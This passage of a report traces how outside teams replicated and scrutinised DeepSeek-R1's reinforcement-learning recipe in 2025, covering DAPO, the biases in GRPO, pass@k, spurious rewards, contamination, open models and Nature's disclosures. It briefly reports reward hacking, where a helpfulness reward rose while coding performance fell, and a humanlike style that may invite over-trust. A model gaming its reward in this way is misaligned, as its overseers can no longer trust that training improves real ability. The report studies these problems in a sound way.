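If the second network estimates a 20% chance of success after a poor start and the answer turns out right, the next token has an advantage of 0.8. Once the model has recovered and the estimate has risen to 90%, later tokens have an advantage of only 0.1.

Developers often add a discount, so that the final reward counts for less the further a token is from the end. With the common setting of 0.95 per token, the direct influence of the final reward falls to 0.6% after 100 tokens and almost to zero after 1,000. The second network's estimates then have to carry the signal back to the start of the answer. That may be acceptable for a short chat reply, but a chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens. When the team used 0.95, its model learned more slowly and training became unstable. Removing the discount solved the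 problem.

Hu and colleagues also removed the format reward and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and found that training went better without that penalty. Progress soon stopped when they trained on only the 7,500 training problems from MATH, so they assembled about 129,000 problems. After 1,100 updates, they selected about 13,000 that the model still solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 updates.

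About 72,000 of the 129,000 problems came mainly from Open-R1's dataset, according to the survey. Hugging Face had chosen and checked those problems partly by having R1 solve them. Hu and colleagues trained only on the problems and final answers, so their model did not learn from R1's reasoning, but Hugging Face had still used R1's weights to help prepare the data.

Hu and colleagues said they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. The number of steps is a poor measure of cost, because steps vary in size. Each of the team's steps used 64 answers to each of 128 problems, so 1,200 steps came to about 9.8 million answers. DeepSeek had not said how many answers its steps used. The team gave no figure for chip-hours or money.

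Open-Reasoner-Zero confirmed DeepSeek's central claim, that a base model can learn to reason at length from a reward based on checking its final answers. It used PPO instead of DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, which showed that GRPO was not essential. TinyZero had also used PPO, according to the survey. The more valuable information in the R1 paper was therefore that such a simple reward worked on a base model if the developer trained it for long enough.

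### DAPO and the cost of missing details

Another team, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tried the same experiment with GRPO and reported it in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Their plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result, or about five of the 30 problems. They concluded that DeepSeek had probably left important details out of its paper. By 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release, they had raised the score to 50% with four changes, which they added one at a time.

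| Training method | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41% | 3 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| + keep only questions with mixed results | 50% | 8 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% | |

The length limit caused trouble because a training program that cuts off a long answer marks it as wrong by default, which randomly penalizes sound reasoning that only needed more space. Yu and colleagues first excluded unfinished answers from the update. They then added a gradual penalty so that the model could learn to shorten its answers before reaching the limit. The penalty started at 16,384 tokens and reached a full point at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a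 correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, scored +0.5.

The change to clipping was meant to keep the model's answers varied. In plain GRPO, the answers to a question soon became nearly identical, and a model that always gives the same answer cannot discover a better one. Clipping makes this worse by limiting every increase to the same proportion. With the usual clip ratio of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability. A token that reached the limit in every batch would then rise from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. They kept the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training reduce the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

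The change to token weighting altered the formula that DeepSeek had published in two versions. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each answer counts equally. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, a token in the long answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long, repetitive answer only lightly, and the model learns little from a long answer with good reasoning. Yu and colleagues gave every token the same weight, regardless of the length of its answer. This added only a point to the score, but it made training more stable and stopped answers from growing through repetition.

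The largest gain came from discarding questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong. As a model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time. If half of a batch of 512 questions are too easy, the model learns from only 256, and the update becomes noisier. Yu and colleagues kept drawing questions until they had 512 with mixed results. This took more sampling but hardly any more time overall, because the few longest answers usually determine how long a batch takes, and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score.

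They also collected about 17,000 problems and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number, which the checking program could check with fewer mistakes. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asked for the sum of its three numbers, 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. The team released the dataset along with its code and settings.

The 17-point gap is the best available measure of how much DeepSeek's omissions hurt performance, but it is rough. It is the number of points a capable team lost by using standard settings where DeepSeek had not published its own. Some of the gap may have come from training on different problems, since DeepSeek had also withheld its training problems. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem makes each score precise for one trained model, but a second training run might have scored a point or two higher or lower, so the smallest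 gains in the table are uncertain. The gains also depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* supports the low baseline, since its GRPO run on the same base model reached 27.2% after training on fewer and easier problems. Yu and colleagues cited seven papers as evidence that other groups had struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, but two of those papers came out in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

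Open-Reasoner-Zero passed DeepSeek's score in the same month without any of DAPO's four changes. Hu and colleagues' setup avoided some of the problems that DAPO solved. They made one update per batch of answers, so clipping never took effect, whereas Yu and colleagues made 16. They also used PPO, which can learn from a question whose answers are all correct, as long as the second network had not already predicted that. There was more than one way to fill the gaps in DeepSeek's paper, and each team had to find its own. Outsiders could not compare their solutions with DeepSeek's until the company disclosed more settings in September.

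The DAPO team did not report how much money it spent, but more than 30 people contributed, with backing from one of China's largest technology companies. A few paragraphs from DeepSeek on clipping, length limits and the choice of problems might have saved them much of the eight weeks. They might still have had to experiment, because DeepSeek's settings suited its own models, and Yu and colleagues found that small changes in data or settings could lead to large differences by the end of a run.

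### Who took part

| Project | Who ran it | Starting model | Training problems | Best AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | University of California, Berkeley, and collaborators | Qwen2.5, up to 7B | Countdown puzzles | not tested |
| DeepScaleR | academic researchers, advised by two Berkeley professors | R1's distilled 1.5B model | 40,000 | 43.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | two universities and TikTok | ten base models | about 8,000 | 27.2% |
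| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun and Tsinghua | Qwen2.5, up to 32B | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| DAPO | ByteDance, Tsinghua and Hong Kong | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 50% |

The release brought in people who could not have attempted this work in 2024. A student could now run a puzzle experiment for the price of a meal, and a university group could improve a very small model for a few thousand dollars. Ji and colleagues also mention an implementation of GRPO from Fudan University with about 300 lines of core code, and a Chinese-language tutorial by the volunteer community Datawhale. But the two teams that matched DeepSeek's score on a 32-billion-parameter model both had access to a company's chips, and none of these projects retrained a model as large as R1.

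The survey shows roughly how far the recipe had spread after about 100 days. Zhang and colleagues list 15 models that outside teams had trained by reinforcement learning. Five used GRPO as DeepSeek had published it, three used PPO, and seven used modified or different algorithms. All 15 teams rewarded correct final answers, sometimes with an extra reward for format or length, and none is listed as using a process reward model. This differs sharply from the search trees and graded steps of the previous autumn, although a survey of R1 replications would naturally include projects that resembled R1. Zhang and colleagues also describe 16 open datasets of problems with checkable answers, from universities, start-ups and large companies, including Tencent and Microsoft.

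Broader measures of R1's influence are less precise. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. This is one researcher's impression, and "inspired" is a broad term. By then people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model there, but that count includes downloads by hobbyists, companies and automatic systems, and doesn't measure use of the recipe. The approach was still in use in 2026, when *Ring-Zero* applied reinforcement learning without SFT to a model with a trillion parameters.

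### How much credit belongs to Qwen

Fourteen of the 15 models in the survey started from Qwen, either directly or through one of DeepSeek's distilled versions. The other, from Xiaomi, started from the company's own base model. Some of the results that outsiders credited to DeepSeek's recipe may therefore be due to the text Alibaba used to train Qwen.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to search the models' answers for habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already did these things often before any reinforcement learning, and training changed them very little. The researchers attributed this to the large amount of machine-written text in Qwen's training data. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that checking and reflection were almost absent in Qwen2.5-32B early in training and appeared later. But they gave single answers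 as examples, whereas Zeng, Huang and colleagues measured how often the habits occurred. Other experiments in 2025 also found that Qwen models respond unusually to this kind of training.

Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that the recipe can do more than bring out behaviors a model already has. Checking and backtracking appeared in almost none of its answers before the training and in about half afterward. Its AIME score rose from 0.5% to 13.1%, close to the 14.2% that Qwen2.5-14B reached with the same training.

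The researchers also measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained Mistral model was still 13 to 30 points ahead of the untrained one. The untrained model should have caught up over many attempts if training had only made Mistral choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Other researchers soon disputed whether reinforcement learning in general does more than that.

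The results from smaller models outside the Qwen family were less favorable to the recipe. Llama-3.1-8B doubled its average score and began to check its work, yet it still solved almost no AIME problems. The recipe clearly improved Llama, but a team that had only Llama would never have reported matching o1-preview.

So Qwen probably explains much of why the scores were so high and how outsiders reached them so cheaply, but it does not explain their timing. The Qwen2.5 models came out in the same month as o1-preview, four months before DeepSeek published its recipe. The university teams that spent the autumn of 2024 trying to copy o1 used models of this kind without getting such results from reinforcement learning. Alibaba did not need DeepSeek's paper, since its own QwQ preview had reached 50% on AIME in November. But it had not explained how, and other users of Qwen got a working method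 only when DeepSeek published one.

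## March to December 2025: what outside researchers found wrong or unexplained in the recipe

Within two months of R1's release, outside teams had shown that DeepSeek's recipe worked, at least on Qwen models, but it was much less clear why. Other researchers then tested the algorithm, the base model and the reward separately. Some of their results cast doubt on the replications as well as on DeepSeek's own account.

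### Two biases in GRPO

On 21 March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore reported two faults in GRPO in their paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

One fault is that the version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. The DAPO team had dropped this division four days before Liu and colleagues' paper, because it made training too lenient towards long, repetitive answers. Liu and colleagues pointed out that, with the division, training penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long, and rewards each token of a correct answer more when the answer is short. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers should therefore grow longer.

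Liu and colleagues argued that the formula could explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many readers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason. They removed the division and the one behind the second fault, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". On a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers got longer as the reward rose under both algorithms, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with about the same accuracy.

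It is uncertain whether R1-Zero had this problem, because DeepSeek had not said which of its two published formulas it used. Liu and colleagues also found the fault in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, which divided by answer length even though PPO's formula does not.

The second fault concerns problem difficulty and comes from dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one of 16 answers to a hard problem is correct, that answer has an advantage of +3.87. If eight are correct, each has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1.0. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5.

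Comparing single answers exaggerates the effect, because the balanced problem has eight correct answers to reinforce and the hard problem has only one. The absolute values of the advantages in the whole group add up to 7.7 for the hard problem and 16 for the balanced one. Without the division, they would add up to 1.9 and 8. So the division raises the hard problem's weight from about a quarter of the balanced one's to about half. It does the same for a problem the model almost always solves, where there is little left to learn.

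Liu and colleagues called this a bias because neither division belongs in the formula if the only aim is to raise the average reward. A developer might still want extra weight on hard problems. In a simulated run on 6,000 problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO put 17.0% of its total push on problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. They also found that the hardest quarter of the problems ended with an average success rate of 99%.

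Later experiments suggest that neither fault matters much for accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports the length bias, but *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same trends when its tests were repeated with the corrected formula. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried dividing by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all. The three versions performed about equally well. Liu and colleagues' correction mainly saves tokens, which is useful because generating answers accounts for so much of the cost.

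They also showed that a good result could cost little. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for mathematics went from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100 chips. At the rate the DeepScaleR team paid, that training would have cost about $260. With one attempt per problem, the scores correspond to five and 13 problems out of 30.

### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

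DeepSeek had attributed R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider to reinforcement learning alone. Liu and colleagues tested this by running V3's base model on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's template. Even before any reinforcement learning, the model sometimes stopped to reconsider, writing in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To avoid counting stray uses of "wait", they counted a passage as self-correction only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini flagged it.

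Training made R1-Zero correct itself more often than the base model did. R1-Zero also correctly answered most of the questions the base model got wrong, but Liu and colleagues doubted that self-correction was the reason. For each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered, they drew 100 answers and compared those in which it reconsidered with those in which it didn't. On nearly half the questions, the reconsidered answers were no more accurate. This makes the "aha moment" a poor measure of progress, though self-correction may still help the model find solutions during training.

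### Whether training adds ability or only reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models already had the ability as well as the habit. It used pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is close to 100% because it will almost certainly solve both problems at least once. If training raises its success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

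Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. They used models other teams had released, including those from SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO, and trained some of their own. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on 821 competition problems as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 others from the same collection.

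| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The version trained with SimpleRL-Zoo's recipe solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to find some that it could find before.

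The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm hardly mattered. The researchers trained the same model with six, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO, and pass@1 on the new problems ended between 23.8% and 28.1%. DAPO needed three to six times as many answers per batch as the others. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation had apparently taught a model solutions that its base model could not find. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts.

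With so many attempts, a model can be right by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that a model could guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest of those left. The base model had reached the right answer on seven. They set one aside as ambiguous and found sound solutions to five of the other six. For the trained model, they found sound solutions to four of six. The samples are small, and soundness is difficult to judge. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The pattern was the same in programming, which is better evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

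The table also shows that between updates 150 and 450, the score for one attempt rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones. Most of the loss at 256 attempts came in the same period. The model may have been adapting too closely to a small set of problems, which a developer with more problems could avoid. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result, and they did not test R1-Zero.

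### Replies from longer training and smaller models

SimpleRL-Zoo had already found an exception in Mistral-Small-24B, which after training stayed well ahead of its base model at up to 128 attempts. Another came from ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, it ran for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and the model found kinds of solution that its base model had not. ProRL needed several measures to keep the run stable, including a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In Yue and colleagues' much shorter runs, a penalty of that kind had made pass@128 considerably worse.

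None of these experiments could settle the dispute, because nobody outside the companies knew what data the base models had been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own base models. (This is Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of machine-written arithmetic stories, such as ones about counting animals in several zoos. Each story took two to ten operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on stories of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

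On stories of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues. On longer stories, the result depended on the training problems. When the model was trained on stories of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose even on stories of 15 to 20 operations that it had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on stories that were already easy, or on those of 17 to 20 operations, did not produce such gains. The researchers called the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and argued that the two sides had tested different levels of difficulty.

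A second experiment varied the settings of the stories. When examples from a new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the original training text, reinforcement learning could not transfer the model's skills to that setting. At 1% it could, even though those examples were all very simple.

These models are thousands of times smaller than V3, and arithmetic stories have an orderly structure that most reasoning lacks. Still, the explanation fits results on larger models. The DAPO team's biggest gain came from discarding problems that the model always or never solved. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models only on hard problems was slower than training them on all the problems. However, the models trained this way solved more of the problems that their base models had failed in every attempt.

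Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that rewarding correct steps, known as process rewards, reduced reward hacking. DeepSeek had rejected process rewards largely because it could not label steps reliably. In the synthetic stories, a program can identify every correct step, so the experiment shows what process rewards can do when the labels are reliable.

### Rewards that had nothing to do with the answer

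In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that the reward did not need to be right. The 14 authors included Nathan Lambert, whose team had named RLVR. They trained the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with various bad ones. Shao and colleagues gave these gains on the 500 MATH problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
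|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. They should have had no effect, because a correct answer is as likely as a wrong one to receive a positive advantage, so the updates should cancel out over time. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

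Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, which holds back rare tokens more than common ones, as the DAPO team had noticed. Random rewards push rare and common tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing program code, and doing so more often could have raised their scores. Clipping has no effect when a team makes only one update per batch, so it cannot explain every run.

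A second group suspected contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen's training text. *Checking the Checkers* relays the main evidence. When given the first 60% of each MATH problem, the Qwen model correctly filled in the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards switch the model from working out answers to recalling them. The completion test shows that Qwen had seen the questions. It is only indirect evidence that Qwen had seen the answers, though websites usually publish the two together.

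Other research disputed both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that found the clipping effect too weak to matter. The study also found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, which the researchers attributed to the models' strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

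Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had a more mundane objection, about how the models were tested. They compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, beginning with *Spurious Rewards*, against the scores the same models had received in official releases or standardised tests. If a paper's starting score is too low, part of the gain it reports comes from poor testing. They argued that a trained model should at least beat what its base model can do with a better prompt, which requires no training.

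Liu and colleagues had already measured how much the prompt matters for the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues used.

| Prompt | 500 MATH problems | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alibaba's template | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples, then the question | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| The question alone | 69.0% | 38.2% |

Removing Alibaba's template raised the MATH score by 18 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Liu and colleagues suspected that Alibaba had trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, so that adding a template made it perform worse. If so, much of the reinforcement learning may just reverse the harm done by the template.

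They tested the idea by training another model, Llama-3.2-3B, on such text. Without extra training, the model averaged 3.3% on the five tests, and reinforcement learning raised this to only 6.8%. After training on mathematical web text, it averaged 6.0% before reinforcement learning and 14.8% after. After further training on questions joined to answers, it scored 0.1% with R1-Zero's template before reinforcement learning and 20.7% after. By the usual measure, the gain in score, this last model learned most from reinforcement learning, although it had acquired much of its mathematics beforehand.

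All this weakens some of the early replications more than others. Gains on the MATH problems are the least trustworthy because the collection dates from 2021. Comparisons between two ways of training the same base model, like the DAPO team's, are safer because both versions start with the same memorized material. A gain shown only in Qwen, on an old test and from a low starting score, is not good evidence that the recipe teaches reasoning.

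### What fully open models made possible

Researchers had to use Qwen's sentence completions to infer what it had memorised. They would not have needed to do this with a model whose training text was public, such as OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute first released in November 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which came with its full training data, code and logs, and thousands of copies saved at different points in training.

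Researchers can use the saved copies to test when a model becomes responsive to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of OLMo 2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Another experiment replaced the problems with random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction to solve a maths problem came before them. So random rewards can bring out ability in a model other than Qwen, but how much depends on its earlier training and on the prompt.

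In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model they built partly for this kind of work. They pointed out that the leading open research on RLVR had all started from models with undisclosed training text, and said this led to problems such as bad rewards that seem to work and gains from fixing a template. Their release includes every dataset, with samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for groups that cannot afford to train on all of it. It also includes a set of problems for training the base model directly by reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. They removed any problems that overlapped with the earlier training text.

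A researcher who suspects contamination in Olmo 3 can search its training text for the test questions. If random rewards raise the model's score on questions that do not appear there, memorised answers cannot be the reason. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included chains of thought in the later part of the base model's training, so a researcher who thinks it learned to correct itself by imitation can find the examples and retrain a small model without them.

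A model could be open and still perform well. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.3% and 56.3% for R1's distilled model of the same size. But developing such a model was expensive. An earlier 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding most of the research behind it.

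### How results grow with computing power

OpenAI's launch post for o1 had shown accuracy rising smoothly with the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, but not how OpenAI had produced the curve. Khatri and colleagues published such a curve together with the method. They fitted the results of each run to

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

where R is the share of answers that are correct after C chip-hours, R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited computing power, M is the number of chip-hours at which it has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. Suppose a run starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with M at 2,000 hours and B at 2. It reaches 40% after 2,000 hours and 56% after 6,000, but another 14,000 hours add less than four points.

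The formula separates how quickly a method learns from how well it can eventually perform. Methods that learn quickly look better in short experiments, but Khatri and colleagues found that some fell behind in longer runs. Small batches, for instance, did well early and then stalled. Several choices that outside teams had worked on that spring, such as how to penalise long answers, mostly affected learning speed.

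The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio that GRPO clips. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, a fix that the developers of MiniMax-M1 had identified, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The fix made less difference once the researchers had combined it with their other improvements, though it still helped a larger model.

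They called the combined method ScaleRL and tested it by using the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model to predict its performance at 100,000. The prediction was close. They measured performance on held-out problems from the training collection, so the result shows that progress is predictable on familiar material but is weaker evidence about new kinds of problem.

The whole study used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Khatri and colleagues gave no price. At $2 an hour, the figure that Ettinger and colleagues used for the older H100, it would come to $800,000, and a GB200 hour normally costs more. Several of the researchers had university posts, but they did the work at Meta. They complain that progress in this field depends on experiments too large for most academics. Their results partly remedy this by letting a team judge a method from the early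 part of its curve, though the fits ignore roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run. A university can use these results but could hardly have produced them, since the main comparisons took 16,000 hours each, four times as many as the whole of DeepScaleR and on much faster chips.

### What each discovery depended on

| Discovery | Recipe | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's biases | The formula | Any small base model | Not needed |
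| Self-correction before training | R1-Zero's template | V3's base model and R1-Zero | Needed to find its origin |
| Fewer problems solved at high k | Yes | Base models and their trained versions | Needed to know what was new to the model |
| The edge of competence | GRPO | Not needed | The researchers wrote their own |
| Gains from random rewards | Yes | Qwen, and other models for comparison | Needed to explain them |
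| Scaling curves | Yes | An ordinary base model | Not needed |

Most of this research used the recipe but not R1. Only the work on self-correction and distillation needed models that DeepSeek had trained. If DeepSeek had published its paper but withheld the weights, researchers could still have found the biases, the effect of random rewards and the scaling curves.

However, publishing the formula had not been enough to attract scrutiny, which fits Schneier's caution about open code. The division by length had been in print since *DeepSeekMath* appeared in February 2024, 13 months before Liu and colleagues criticised it, and some PPO code had contained the same mistake for longer. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed what the formula could do, which gave people a reason to read it closely.

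The unreleased training data did the most lasting damage. Researchers argued for months about why random rewards helped Qwen, and part of the answer is in training data that only Alibaba can search. DeepSeek could not have settled the argument by releasing more of its own work.

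## September 2025: what peer review added to the public record

On 17 September 2025, 240 days after R1's release, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) came with a supplement of more than 70 pages, several times the length of the January 2025 preprint. DeepSeek replaced the preprint with the revised text in January 2026.

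Scientific American reported that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added details about its training, data and safety. Comparing this account of the training with the one from January shows much of what DeepSeek had first left out.

### The missing settings

Until September, outsiders who wanted DeepSeek's own settings for GRPO had to start from those in *DeepSeekMath*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* shows how much the settings used for R1-Zero differed from them.

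| Setting | *DeepSeekMath*, February 2024 | R1-Zero, disclosed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 millionth | 3 millionths |
| Price of drifting, β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, then 65,536 from update 8,200 |
| Updates per batch of answers | 1 | 16 |

A team that copied the older values would have penalised drift from the reference model 40 times as heavily. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 updates, so the penalty applied only to drift from a recent version of R1-Zero.

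The most surprising number is the clip ratio, which DeepSeek set to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, instead of the usual 0.2. In GRPO's formula, a ratio of 10 sets the limits at −9 and 11 times a token's old probability, and the lower limit never applies because probabilities cannot be negative. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to 11% before clipping stops rewarding further increases, compared with 1.2% at the usual setting. DeepSeek explained that a low ratio keeps the model from learning from many tokens and worsens its performance, while a high ratio can make training unstable.

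That explanation is about tokens, which suggests that DeepSeek's program clips each token separately. But the formula in the supplement is still for whole answers, so outsiders still could not tell whether R1-Zero's training had the length bias that Liu and colleagues found in the per-token version.

The longer output limit also matters for interpreting R1-Zero's "aha moment". DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. It took this as a sign that reinforcement learning played a key role. But these are total counts, and R1-Zero's answers had also grown much longer. "Wait" became common only after about update 8,000, which DeepSeek interpreted as the model learning different kinds of reflection at different stages. DeepSeek doubled the output limit at update 8,200, so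 some of the increase may reflect longer answers.

### What each stage of R1's training did

In January, DeepSeek published scores only for R1-Zero and the finished R1. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* adds scores for three intermediate versions of the model, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1, after the cold start | Dev2, after reinforcement learning | Dev3, after SFT on 800,000 examples | R1 |
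|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero scored within two points of R1 on AIME. The version made with the cold-start examples was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but 19 points worse at mathematics, and the later stages recovered most of that loss. For a university team interested only in mathematics, most of R1's four-stage procedure was unnecessary. Most of R1's advantage over R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench had appeared by the second stage, but almost half of its advantage on Codeforces came in the last stage.

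DeepSeek also explained why R1's reasoning sounds so human. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek called its motive "primarily product-driven", attributed the style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and acknowledged that it might lead users to trust the model too much. In the January paper, DeepSeek had disclosed that annotators cleaned up the examples, but not that it had deliberately given the model this voice.

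The last stage used neural reward models, and the supplement charts a case of reward hacking with the one that judged helpfulness. Over about 700 updates, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards from these models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates. In January it had warned against neural rewards without showing evidence, so the chart was useful to anyone deciding how long to train with them.

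### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek valued its chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Part of the work | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
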